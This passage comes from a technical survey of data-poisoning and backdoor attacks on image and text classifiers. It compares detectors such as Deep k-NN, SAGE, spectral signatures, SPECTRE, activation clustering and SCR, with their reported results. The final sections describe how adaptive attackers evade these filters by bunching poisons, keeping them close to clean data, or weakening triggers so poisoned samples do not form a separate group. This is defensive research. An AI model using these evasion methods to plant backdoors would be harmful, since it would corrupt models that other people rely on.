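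The large fall in ASR is harder to explain, since most of the poisons remained. The vote may catch the poisons that matter most, because an image whose features have moved into another class fails the vote and may also be the kind that makes the attack work. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* supports this idea with a different detector, which compares each image with the average features of every class. Most of the poisons it missed had failed to poison a model trained on them. This could explain the feature-collision results, because many of those poisons fail. It is a weaker explanation for gradient matching, where nearly all the poisons worked.

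The comparison with Meta-Sift also suggests that it matters which poisons a filter removes. Against gradient matching at a limit of 22, both methods found fewer than 60 poisons, but the ASR was 5% after Deep k-NN and 60% after Meta-Sift. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 20 trials. The feature-collision results are less certain, since a fall from 15% to 0% is only three trials.

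Some of the protection against gradient matching may have come from a difference in training. The undefended models had a clean accuracy of about 95%, compared with about 90% after Deep k-NN, although the filter removed less than 0.5% of the data. Deleting so few images should not lower accuracy by five percentage points, and whatever did lower it may also have weakened the attack. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the models trained after Meta-Sift had similarly low accuracy yet were more vulnerable. In the other two attacks, accuracy hardly changed after Deep k-NN.

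A useful control would be to remove the same number of poisons at random, retrain in the same way, and compare the ASR.

### A vote that includes known poisons

Han and colleagues' own detector, SAGE, takes a vote on whether a sample is poisoned instead of which class it belongs to. The voters are 22 images that an expert has already checked: two clean ones from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and two poisons. The score of a training image x is

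ĝ(x) = Σ exp(τ · sim(x, j)) g_j / Σ exp(τ · sim(x, j)),

where both sums run over the 22 checked images j. The term sim(x, j) is the cosine similarity of the two feature vectors, g_j is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, and τ controls how much more weight the most similar images get. SAGE removes x if the score is at least 0.5.

Suppose τ is 13 and x has a similarity of 0.8 to both poisons and 0.5 to all 20 clean images. Its score is about 0.83, so SAGE removes it. Because clean images outnumber poisons by ten to one, SAGE removes x only if its similarity to the poisons exceeds its similarity to the clean images by at least ln(10)/τ, or about 0.18 here.

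Han and colleagues report two values of τ, about 13 and about 3.5, for what appears to be the same feature extractor. If τ is 3.5, the required difference would be 0.66 and SAGE would keep the image in the example.

The features come from a network trained on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset, so the poison does not affect them. The network learns to predict each image's class by a similarity-weighted vote among reference images, which makes its features suited to nearest-neighbour voting.

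#### Results on triggerless attacks

Because of its high detection rate, reported earlier, SAGE reduced the attack success rate to zero for feature collision and Bullseye Polytope and to at most 5% for gradient matching. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean. EPIC, which drops samples that look isolated during training, achieved a similar attack success rate against gradient matching but removed about 20,000 images, compared with fewer than 900 for SAGE.

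Balancing the clean voters across classes mattered more than how many there were. When Han and colleagues chose them at random instead of by class, SAGE needed about five verified poisons to find most of the other poisons. It also wrongly removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images, compared with about 200 when the voters were balanced.

On Tiny ImageNet, a larger dataset with 200 classes, SAGE found only 126 of 250 Bullseye Polytope poisons, but the ASR still fell from 30% to 10%. Deep k-NN found 78, and the ASR fell to 20%.

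The most laborious part of using SAGE is finding the first two poisons. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, an expert inspecting images at random would need to look at about 200 on average to find two. If the expert recognised only 14% of clean-label poisons, as the annotators mentioned earlier did, they would need to look at about 1,400.

#### Results on clean-label backdoors

Han and colleagues also tested SAGE on four clean-label backdoors, each of which poisoned 10% of one class, which is 1% of the dataset. One, Narcissus, uses an optimised trigger. The other three, the Wicked attacks, use fixed triggers and poison selected images. The methods they compared with SAGE mostly look for groups of poisoned samples.

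| Attack | ASR with no defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion Training | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2 | 13.1 | 4.3 | 12.4 | 9.9 | 4.5 |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7 | 27.2 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 80.7 | 7.0 |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8 | 46.2 | 93.8 | 56.1 | 56.8 | 10.2 |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7 | 34.0 | 93.8 | 76.1 | 76.1 | 7.2 |
| Clean accuracy (range) | 94.5–95.2 | 92.8–94.9 | 90.2–94.7 | 90.5–94.3 | 91.5–94.8 | 45.9–55.1 |

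Among methods that left a usable model, SAGE gave the best protection against the Wicked attacks. FLARE had a lower ASR, but its models classified only about half of the clean images correctly. The backdoors still worked much of the time after SAGE, with an ASR of 27% to 46%. SAGE's advantage came partly from having two confirmed poisons, which the other methods lacked.

Han and colleagues did not test SAGE against an adaptive attacker. They argue that an attacker would not know which images the expert will check and might not have the feature extractor. But they acknowledge that an attacker could make the poisoned images differ from one another without knowing which will be checked, so that two examples reveal little about the rest.

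### What the vote should do with backdoors

The original tests of deep k-NN used no triggers. Its effect on a backdoor should depend on whether the poisoned image's label is false and on where the features come from. Most of the predictions below are based on where Huang, Li and colleagues found poisoned images in the feature spaces of networks trained with and without labels.

| Poison | Features from a network trained on the poisoned data and labels | Features without the poison's influence |
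|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | The poison lies near other poisons or the target class, which share its label. It should pass. | The poison lies near its true class, whose label is different. It should fail. |
| Clean-label | The poison lies near other poisons, which share its label. It should pass. | The poison lies near its true class, which shares its label. It should usually pass. |

#### Dirty-label backdoors

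Direct tests support both predictions for false labels. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) used FLIP, a backdoor attack that changes training labels but not images. The attacker chooses the false labels so that training on them imitates training on images with a trigger. Flipping 3% of CIFAR-10's labels gave an attack success rate of 99.7% when the trigger appeared on trucks and the target was "deer".

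One experiment scored each sample by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that had a different label, and changed only the network that supplied the features. For an attack that made the model classify dogs as cats, the AUC was 54.6% with a network trained on the poisoned labels and 96.7% with DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels. Training the original type of network on correct labels gave 99.5%, so the low score came from fitting the false labels, not from the type of network. However, DINOv2 already grouped CIFAR-10 images by class very well, and it might do worse on other data, such as medical scans.

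This result shows that a network can learn false labels well enough that a vote among nearest neighbours misses them. It does not directly test whether triggered images cluster together and so keep one another from being detected, because FLIP leaves no trigger in the training images.

Wang and colleagues tested the vote on images with visible triggers, using features learned without labels and a k of half the class size. The filter removed about 97% of 1,000 poisons, leaving 32, but the ASR stayed at 68.9%. In Han and colleagues' tests, deep k-NN missed most poisons but stopped most attacks. The difference may be that the model learns the same rule from every image with the same trigger, so 32 were enough. A triggerless attack has to move the decision boundary past one particular image, so its success may depend more on exactly which poisons survive.

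The relabelling step helped because training on images with the trigger and their true labels taught the model not to associate the trigger with the target class. Across four triggers, filtering and relabelling together left an ASR of 2.6% to 4.2%. Relabelling without removing the other rejected images left it at 79.8%. With no attack, the procedure lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.5% to 91.7%.

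As in the CLIP experiments, AUC did not reliably predict how well removing images protected the model. In the dog-to-cat attack, Dey and Islam removed the 2,728 images that the neighbour vote ranked most suspicious and retrained, which left an ASR of 53.6%. A score that compared each image with the average features of every class had a slightly lower AUC, 95.1%, but left an ASR of 25.7% after the same number of removals. It ranked more of the poisoned images in the top 2,728.

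Some false labels also match the labels of many neighbours. With DINOv2 features, a label of "cat" would have matched at least half of the neighbours for 265 dog images. A label of "deer" would not have done so for any truck image, and in the truck-to-deer attack the vote reduced the ASR to 8.6%.

#### Clean-label backdoors

No one seems to have tested Deep k-NN directly on clean-label backdoors. Han and colleagues left it out of their backdoor comparison, though they describe it as suited to clean-label attacks and say it offers no advantage when labels are false. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, instead lists nearest-neighbour checks among the tools for dirty-label poisoning and describes clean-label attacks as far harder to detect.

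The survey's view fits the evidence on backdoors better. The vote requires only that most labels in each neighbourhood be true, and it caught false labels in both Wang and colleagues' and Dey and Islam's experiments. It worked on triggerless clean-label poisons because their features had moved into another class. A clean-label backdoor can work without that shift in features, since the model only has to associate the trigger with the image's existing label.

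The vote might still catch a clean-label backdoor that also disguises the image's content, if the features come from a network trained on clean, labelled data. The disguise could push the image's features into another class, and the vote would then remove the image.

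## Detectors that look for a group of similar samples

The k-distance and Deep k-NN compare each sample with its own neighbours, so they can miss a poison whose surroundings look ordinary. But a network that has learned a trigger tends to shift the feature vectors of all the poisons carrying it in roughly the same direction. Each shift may be small compared with the normal variation in the class, but hundreds of them together stretch the class or split it in two. Some detectors look for this stretching or splitting instead of for isolated samples. They usually find a larger group of poisons more easily, whereas a larger group makes masking worse for the k-distance.

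### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues proposed one of the first detectors of this kind in 2018:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. For each class, collect the feature vectors z_1, …, z_n of its samples and compute their mean, z̄.
3. Subtract z̄ from each vector and stack the results as the rows of a matrix. Find the matrix's top right singular vector v, which is the direction along which the class varies most.
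4. Give each sample the score τ_i = ((z_i − z̄) · v)².
5. Remove the 1.5m samples with the highest scores from each class, where m is the largest number of poisons the defender thinks there could be.
6. Train a new network on the rest.

The score works if the poisons are what stretches the class most. Let ε be their share of the class and Δ the difference between the poisoned and clean means. The covariance matrix of the whole class is then

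Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The last term adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the direction of the shift. In the earlier masking example, with 25 poisons at 10 and 100 clean samples around 0, this term accounts for 16 of the total variance of 16.8. Those poisons were within the cutoff of three standard deviations, but ranking the samples by score would expose them, because each poison would score 64, compared with 25 for a clean sample at −3.

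Tran and colleagues prove that if neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction and ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε, some cutoff along v leaves less than a fraction ε of each group on the wrong side. When poisons make up 9.1% of the class, this guarantee requires their mean to be about 8σ from the clean mean. At 1%, it requires about 24σ. The detector may work at shorter distances, but a smaller group generally needs a larger shift.

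#### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 images with a small mark and a false label to a class of 5,000 clean images. In all but two runs of their main experiment, filtering left at most 14 poisoned images. After retraining, the attack success rate was within two percentage points of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The two exceptions, with 57 and 24 of 250 poisoned images left, were the runs in which the network had learned the backdoor least well.

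The direction of the feature vectors mattered more than their length, since the lengths of clean and poisoned vectors overlapped substantially but their projections on v separated clearly. The method also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into a single class, so it can work despite some variety among clean images.

However, the procedure discards a lot of clean data. With m = 500, it removes 750 images from each of the ten classes because it doesn't identify which class is poisoned. At least 7,000 of those 7,500 images are clean.

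How well the detector works also depends on the kind of attack. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on poisons that do not visibly contain the trigger. For most pairs of classes, the detector flagged 15% of the affected class but found none of the 100 poisons, while flagging the same number of images at random would have found about 15. The poisons were barely separated from the clean images in feature space, so the detector had little shift to find.

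Researchers still study the method in other fields. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models trained on source code.

### SPECTRE and whitening

Spectral signatures can miss a clear shift if the clean samples vary more in some other direction. Suppose the clean samples in a class have a variance of 25 along a direction related to object size and 1 along a second direction. Poisons make up 5% of the class and are centered 10 units from the clean mean along the second direction, but otherwise vary like clean samples. They raise the variance there from 1 to 5.75. Since this is still below 25, v aligns with the size direction, and the poisons get scores similar to those of clean samples.

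SPECTRE, a detector from 2021, first whitens the features, which means rescaling them so that clean samples vary equally in every direction. In the example, the variance along the first direction becomes 1, while the variance along the second stays at 5.75. The direction of greatest variance is now the direction of the shift caused by the trigger.

Whitening needs the covariance of the clean samples alone. If the defender used the covariance of the whole class, the second direction would also shrink to a variance of 1, and no direction would stand out. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives a theoretical construction in which SPECTRE's filter does not reduce the share of poisons if the defender skips whitening or whitens with the covariance of the whole class.

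SPECTRE estimates the clean covariance without knowing which samples are clean:

1. Project the features of a class onto a limited number of its main directions. Robust estimation needs far more samples as the number of dimensions grows.
2. Estimate the mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ with a robust method, which limits how much a minority of samples can distort the result.
3. Replace each projected vector z with Σ̂^(−1/2)(z − μ̂).
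4. Score each sample by its distance from the centre, giving more weight to directions in which the whitened variance is still high.
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores.

SPECTRE's developers tested the first three steps by leaving some of them out. They planted a one-pixel trigger in images of trucks, labelled them "deer" and added them to CIFAR-10. The table shows how many poisoned images each version removed.

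| Poisons added | No whitening | Ordinary covariance | Robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |

Robust estimation made the most difference when there were few poisons. The ordinary covariance still helped somewhat, probably because it makes the score a Mahalanobis distance, which can pick out some poisons without finding their common direction.

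The same experiments suggest that the original spectral signatures method is less reliable than its first results implied. With 250 poisoned samples, the ASR after filtering and retraining was 88% with spectral signatures and 0.1% with SPECTRE. Both methods need an estimate of how many poisoned samples to remove.

### Activation clustering

Instead of looking for a stretched class, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, divided each class into two groups. They reasoned that the network gives clean and poisoned samples the same label for different reasons, so its internal activations should differ. The method has four main steps:

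1. Train a network on the untrusted data and record its last hidden layer's activations for each sample.
2. Separate the samples by label and compress each activation vector to about 10 numbers.
3. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, which chooses the clusters to minimise Σ ‖a_i − c_i‖². Here a_i is the compressed vector of sample i, and c_i is the mean of its cluster.
4. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

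The fourth step is necessary because k-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class. Chen and colleagues tried three tests:

- **Size.** Poisons usually form a small cluster, while clean classes split more evenly, at worst about 70 to 30.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how much closer samples are to their own cluster than to the other one. Poisoned classes usually scored higher, but some scored about the same as clean ones.
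- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without the suspicious cluster, then uses it to classify that cluster. If more samples get one particular other label than keep their own, the cluster is probably poisoned.

Reclassification worked best, but it relies on the poisoned images having false labels. In a clean-label attack, the new network should give the removed images their existing labels, so the cluster would look clean.

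With 10% of the data poisoned, the method separated clean from poisoned handwritten digits with 99.97% accuracy, while clustering the raw pixels reached only 58.6%. The method also found every poisoned review in a set of film reviews, where the trigger was a signature at the end of positive reviews labelled "negative". It still worked when the researchers combined the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class.

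#### Small and large groups

These tests used fairly large groups of poisons, and k-means can miss a smaller group even if it is well separated. Suppose 5,000 clean samples have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the poisons are 5 units from the clean mean. Cutting the clean class in half lowers the total squared distance to the cluster centers by about 3,200. Splitting off 500 poisons lowers it by about 11,400, so k-means finds them. Splitting off 50 poisons lowers it by only about 1,200, so k-means cuts the clean class in half instead.

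*Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2024) found the same weakness in experiments on handwritten digits. Activation clustering worked well when poisoned samples made up 20% to 30% of a class, but poorly below 10%. Above 50%, its AUC fell to about zero because it flagged the smaller cluster, which was now the clean one.

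CCA-UD uses a clustering method that finds dense regions of any size and doesn't need a preset number of clusters. It then subtracts the mean of some trusted clean samples from the mean of each cluster in the same class. If the cluster is poisoned, this difference should contain the effect of the trigger. CCA-UD adds the difference to the features of clean samples from other classes and flags the whole cluster if the network then assigns enough of them to the cluster's class.

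On the digits, CCA-UD caught 96.6% to 98.3% of poisons in three attacks, with an FPR of about 5% in the poisoned class. These averages include cases where poisons made up as much as 55% of the class. CCA-UD can handle such cases because it has a clean reference set, so it doesn't depend on the larger group being clean.

### Semantic Counterfactual Residualization

CCA-UD compares whole clusters with the average clean sample, so it still depends on the clustering to separate the poisons. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, instead compare each sample with a clean version built to resemble it. Their detector, Semantic Counterfactual Residualization (SCR), uses 30 trusted clean images per class by default:

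1. **Rebuild the sample.** Let z be the sample's feature vector and c_1, …, c_30 those of the clean references in its class. SCR chooses weights w_j, none negative and adding up to 1, so that Σ w_j c_j is close to z.
2. **Take the residual.** The residual r = z − Σ w_j c_j is the part of the sample that the clean references cannot reproduce.
3. **Estimate a shared shift.** SCR fits a Gaussian mixture, a model that describes data as overlapping groups, to the residuals of the class. It uses the fit to estimate the direction and strength of any shift that many residuals share.
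4. **Screen the classes.** If the shared shift in a class is too weak, SCR leaves that class alone.
5. **Score along the shift.** In a suspicious class, SCR scores each sample by how strongly its residual aligns with the shared shift. It removes samples above a threshold set from the clean references.

A simplified two-dimensional example shows why the first step helps. Suppose the first coordinate describes the angle of a car, the trigger adds 3 to the second coordinate, and the three clean references are at (−10, 0), (0, 0) and (10, 0).

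| Sample | Distance from the clean mean | Residual from the best mixture | Residual from the nearest reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean car at (9, 0) | 9 | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Poison at (−4, 3) | 5 | (0, 3) | (−4, 3) |
| Poison at (4, 3) | 5 | (0, 3) | (4, 3) |

The clean car is farther from the mean than either poison, so it looks more suspicious by that measure. Subtracting the best mixture of references removes the effect of the car's angle and leaves the same shift in both poisons. If only the nearest reference is subtracted, part of the angle remains in the residuals, which makes their common direction harder to find.

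#### Results on twelve attacks

Yang and colleagues tested twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, eight dirty-label and four clean-label, and nine of these on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The table gives the average TPR and FPR, in per cent, for SCR and four of their eight baselines.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: TPR / FPR | CIFAR-100: TPR / FPR | Tiny ImageNet: TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.71 / 1.96 | 99.87 / 0.43 | 99.81 / 0.23 |
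| SPECTRE | 85.95 / 3.09 | 65.58 / 0.59 | 66.13 / 0.29 |
| SAM-Beatrix | 83.17 / 5.01 | 68.82 / 5.05 | 77.82 / 5.04 |
| Confusion Training | 80.27 / 2.84 | 61.95 / 1.31 | 87.00 / 1.23 |
| SCAn | 39.99 / 0.00 | 65.91 / 0.00 | 65.73 / 0.00 |

SCR detected at least 98% of the poisons in every test, including attacks designed to blend in with clean data. It also found nearly all the clean-label poisons, which a vote among neighbours would be expected to miss. SCAn, which tests whether a class contains two groups, failed to identify the poisoned class in seven of the twelve CIFAR-10 attacks. When it identified the class, it found at least 90% of the poisons with almost no false alarms.

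The average FPR of 1.96% on CIFAR-10 understates the loss in one class. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a detector with this FPR would remove about 970 clean images along with 499 poisons, for a precision of about 34%. If all the removed clean images came from the attacked class, that class would lose about a fifth of its clean images.

After retraining on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the attacked class was moderately lower with SCR (92.95%) than when the researchers removed exactly the poisoned images (95.26%). Overall accuracy differed by less than 0.3 percentage points. SCR reduced the ASR to 0.54%. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of images from each class at random, which left the ASR at 93.56%, so SCR's protection came from removing the right images, not simply from shrinking the attacked class.

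SCR removed nothing from the three datasets when they contained no poison. This result depends on the class screening. Without screening, SCR still caught nearly all the poisons, but the average FPR rose to between 47% and 63%. In a class with no real shift, SCR can still find an accidental pattern in the residuals and flag clean images that fit it.

The poisoned groups were all fairly large, though. Even at an overall rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, the 500 poisons made up about 9% of the images with the target label. In some tests on CIFAR-100, poisons outnumbered the clean images in the class. Detection rates may not be as high with a few dozen poisons in a class of thousands, because the shared shift would be harder to estimate. Yang and colleagues also assume a single target class and leave attacks on several classes to future work.

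### Is a poison's distance or direction more useful?

Yang and colleagues also changed parts of SCR to see which mattered. Each cell again gives the average TPR and FPR in per cent.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCR | 99.71 / 1.96 | 99.87 / 0.43 | 99.81 / 0.23 |
| Rebuild from the mean of all references | 90.51 / 0.58 | 77.48 / 0.01 | 44.44 / 0.04 |
| Rebuild from the nearest reference | 18.13 / 0.16 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
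| Rebuild from the mean of the five nearest | 80.08 / 0.37 | 88.36 / 0.01 | 65.56 / 0.04 |
| Score by the size of the residual | 70.23 / 0.72 | 15.97 / 0.02 | 25.48 / 0.03 |

The second, third and fourth rows change only how SCR rebuilds a sample, so they do not test the standard nearest-neighbour detectors. These versions of SCR use neighbours only to calculate a residual, and they still look for a shared shift afterwards. They also search only 30 clean references from the sample's own class, while the standard detectors usually search the whole dataset or large batches of it.

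The low rates probably reflect missed classes more than missed individual samples. With the nearest reference, the detector flagged no images on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, clean or poisoned, which suggests that no class passed the screening step. The 44.44% for the class mean on Tiny ImageNet is what the detector would get if it caught every poisoned image in four of the nine attacks and none in the other five.

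The last row is a better test of whether isolation is enough. The method there keeps SCR's residuals and class screening, but scores each sample by its distance from its clean reconstruction, ignoring direction. It missed almost 30% of the poisons on CIFAR-10 and most of them on the other two datasets. Many poisons must therefore have been no further from their reconstructions than some clean images were, even though they had shifted in a recognisable direction.

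Part of the drop could come from the threshold, because the FPR also fell. A looser threshold would catch more poisons but also raise more false alarms. A comparison at the same FPR, or by AUC, would measure the benefit of direction more fairly. The result doesn't contradict the k-distance's success on CLIP, where the poisons made up much smaller shares of the data and lay far from most other samples.

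### The cost of clean references

SCR uses 30 references per class by default, which requires 300 verified images for CIFAR-10, 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet. For each of the last two datasets, that is about 6% of the training set. Yang and colleagues tried between 3 and 50 references per class. Detection was worse with very few references and improved little beyond about 30, though adding more continued to reduce false alarms. The set that Han and colleagues used for SAGE on CIFAR-10 had only 22 images, but two of them had to be known poisons.

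The references also have to be clean. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) measured how five defences performed when poisoned or mislabelled samples got into their trusted sets.

| Defence | Bad samples in the trusted set | Measure | Clean trusted set | Contaminated trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector, which finds poisoned images | 1 of 100 | Poisons found | 99.95% | 3.11% |
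| MNTD, which identifies backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | AUC | 99.92% | 62.78% |
| I-BAU, which removes backdoors from models | 8 of 1,000 | ASR | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| Neural Cleanse, also used to remove backdoors | 30 of 1,000 | ASR | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| MW-Net, which trains on data with false labels | 20 of 100 | Accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% |

A contamination rate of 1% or less was enough to ruin the first three methods. The result for MW-Net is less surprising, since a fifth of its trusted samples had false labels. Of the methods in the table, only the Frequency Detector looks for poisoned samples, so the table does not show that other such detectors are equally fragile.

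A later detector was more tolerant of poisoned samples in its trusted data. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that one version of its method had an AUC of 98.4% with clean trusted data, 97.9% when 1% of that data was poisoned, and 93.1% at 5%. Another version fell from 99.7% with clean data to 87.8% at 5%. Poisons in the trusted data made almost no difference if their trigger differed from the one being detected.

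Poisoned references could weaken SCR by allowing it to rebuild the trigger. In the two-dimensional example, adding a poisoned reference at (0, 3) would reduce the residual of the poison at (−4, 3) from 3 units to about 1.1. A poison at (0, 3) would have no residual. The effect in practice would depend on how many references carried the trigger and how much the poisons varied.

#### Finding a clean set inside a poisoned one

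A defender without a trusted source may have to choose references from the suspect data. If 10% of a class is poisoned, 30 images picked at random have about a 96% chance of including at least one poison. Human inspection helps much more when the poisons have false labels than when they have true ones. In Zeng and colleagues' study, annotators missed 10.8% of dirty-label poisons (altered images with false labels), compared with over 86% of clean-label poisons, as mentioned earlier. They also rejected 9.13% of clean images. At those rates, the chance of at least one poison among 30 approved images would be about a third for the dirty-label attacks and 95% for the clean-label ones.

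Choosing the samples with the lowest outlier scores is unreliable too. Zeng and colleagues used several scores to select 100 apparently normal images from a class in which 10% were poisoned. Against a triggerless attack, 87% of the images with the lowest spectral scores were clean, compared with 90% for a random choice. Another method reconstructed a typical example of the class from the trained network and chose the images closest to it. Against the Narcissus backdoor, all 100 images it chose were poisoned, presumably because the network had learned the trigger so well that the typical example resembled the poisoned images.

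Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, looks for a split of the dataset in which a network trained on one part has a high loss on the other. If the first part is clean, the network should do badly on poisoned samples in the second because the attacker changed their images, labels or both. Trying every split would take too long, so Meta-Sift trains a small network to give each sample a weight and selects the samples with the highest weights. It combines several runs to reduce the effect of chance.

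Zeng and colleagues report that the selected sets were entirely clean under a wide range of attacks. Selecting a clean set is easier than finding all the poisons, because the defender can leave out any sample that looks doubtful. This explains how Meta-Sift could do well at this task but find so few poisons in the later comparison with Deep k-NN, where it was used to list suspects.

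## Attackers who know the detector

Most of the attacks described so far do not try to evade a filter. To do so, an adaptive attacker only has to make the detector's assumption about the poison false. Apart from those that use votes among labels, most detectors in the earlier sections assume that poisons are isolated, lie far from clean data, or form a separate group within their class. Researchers have built attacks that break each of these assumptions.

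### When poisons are not isolated

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested detectors that rely on isolation and detectors that rely on distance from clean data. Its attacks aimed to raise a classifier's overall test error, not to plant a backdoor, so there is no attack success rate to report.

In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the victim trained a linear support vector machine to tell two classes apart. The attacker could add poison amounting to at most 3% of the clean data, and the defender then removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, which was more than the attacker had added. Koh and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the clean training data, the training procedure and even the test set, and they argue that a defence should hold up against such an attacker.

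They tried five outlier scores:

- **L2** is the distance from a sample to the centroid of its class.
- **Slab** measures that distance only along the line joining the two class centroids.
- **Loss** is how badly a model trained on all the data fits the sample.
- **SVD** is the part of a sample that lies outside the dataset's main directions of variation.
- **k-NN** is the k-distance, with k = 5.

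They ran each detector separately, and counted an attack as successful only if it raised the error substantially against every one of them.

Koh and colleagues deliberately caused masking by concentrating the poison in a few places, which easily defeated the k-distance score. In a dataset of 4,137 emails, 3% poison is about 124 samples, far more than the five neighbours that the detector checked. Concentration also helps against two of the other scores. A model tends to fit a large group of identical samples more closely than one stray sample, so the poisons' loss falls. A large group can also create one of the dataset's main directions of variation, which lowers the group's SVD score.

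Koh and colleagues prove that bunched poisons can do as much damage as poisons spread over many positions. For a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression, if some set of poisons can produce a given model, then the same number or fewer can produce it from just two positions, one in each class. The proof assumes that the detector accepts a convex region of samples and that this region stays fixed when the poisons move. In practice the region adapts to the poisons, usually in the attacker's favour.

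The experiments support the theory. When Koh and colleagues left out the k-NN and SVD detectors, the attack they tested was no more damaging, so those two detectors had contributed almost nothing. The improved attack raised the error on the emails above 20%, while an older version, which let the poisoned samples scatter and lacked some other refinements, never raised it above 10%.

A defender could delete exact duplicates, but an attacker could evade this by making small random changes to each poison. Scoring in random batches, which worked well in the CLIP experiments, would help less here. With 3% poison, a batch of 1,024 samples would contain about 30 poisons, or about 15 at each of two positions, so k = 5 would still be too small. Batches protect better against backdoors, which often require poisoning a much smaller share of the data than attacks on overall accuracy do.

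### When poisons stay close to clean data

The L2 and slab detectors compare samples with class centroids, and poison making up 3% of the data can't move a centroid far, so concentrating the poison doesn't defeat them. To evade them, Koh and colleagues searched for the most damaging poisons that stayed within both detectors' limits.

This can work because clean samples are spread out, especially when they have thousands of features. Suppose a typical clean email differs from its class average by 1 unit in each of 100 word counts. Its distance from the centroid is √100, or 10. A poison that matches the average on 99 of those words and differs by 10 on the last is the same distance away. The L2 detector treats the two alike, but the poison could have much more influence on how a classifier uses that word.

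| Dataset | Training samples | Features | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | Almost unchanged |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron emails, spam or not | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews, good or bad | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29% |

One of the study's three attacks produced the figures for the two image datasets. On the emails, the same attack raised the error to 13% with 1% poison.

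The distance detectors still helped, because without a limit on distance an attacker can change a linear model almost arbitrarily. The slab detector closes part of the gap in the email example by using only the direction that separates the classes. With 1% poison, leaving out the slab detector raised the attack's error from 5% to 8% on the dogs and fish, and from almost nothing to 4% on the digits.

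Koh and colleagues cite earlier work proving that, at low poisoning rates, no attack can do much harm on the digits dataset if the defender uses both the L2 and slab detectors. This is rare evidence that a filter works against every attack, including ones nobody has thought of. But the guarantee depends on the dataset, and it fails when there is enough poison to move the centroids. With poison equal to 30% of the clean data, an earlier attack raised the error on the digits by 39 percentage points.

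These results are weaker evidence about backdoors in deep networks. The victim's features were fixed in advance, so the attacker could choose exactly where each poison would lie in feature space. When the defender computes features with a network trained on the poisoned data, the attacker chooses the images and labels, but their positions in feature space depend on training. The attacks also had to get past only automatic filters. Koh and colleagues represented texts as word counts, and a set of counts that passes all five detectors may not correspond to any grammatical sentence.

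### When poisons do not form a separate group

Spectral signatures, activation clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE all assume latent separability, meaning that the poisoned and clean samples of a class form separate groups in feature space. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) first confirmed that this assumption held for six existing attacks on CIFAR-10. SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poisoned samples in each. The researchers then looked for an attack that would break the assumption by changing only the training data.

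Qi and colleagues reasoned that poisoned and clean samples separate because a network trained on the trigger only with the target label can learn a signal for it strong enough to override everything else in the image. The network can also learn the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to its normal task. They therefore left the true labels on some of the images with triggers, so that the trigger no longer determines the label by itself and the network has to use the rest of the image too. They also used weaker and more varied triggers in the training data than at test time, so that the poisoned samples would scatter instead of clustering.

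They tested two versions. Adaptive-Blend uses a faint overlay as its trigger, and Adaptive-Patch uses small patches. Each had 150 mislabelled poisons, which is 0.3% of CIFAR-10 and about 3% of the target class. Adaptive-Blend also had 150 triggered images with true labels, and Adaptive-Patch had 300. The table compares each version with an ordinary attack that uses the same kind of trigger. Each detector's figure is the percentage of mislabelled poisons it found.

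| | Ordinary overlay | Adaptive-Blend | Ordinary patches | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR with no defence | 89.0 | 76.5 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| Spectral signatures | 53.8 | 13.3 | 62.7 | 10.0 |
| Activation clustering | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCAn | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 0.0 |
| SPECTRE | 96.4 | 6.9 | 94.7 | 0.0 |

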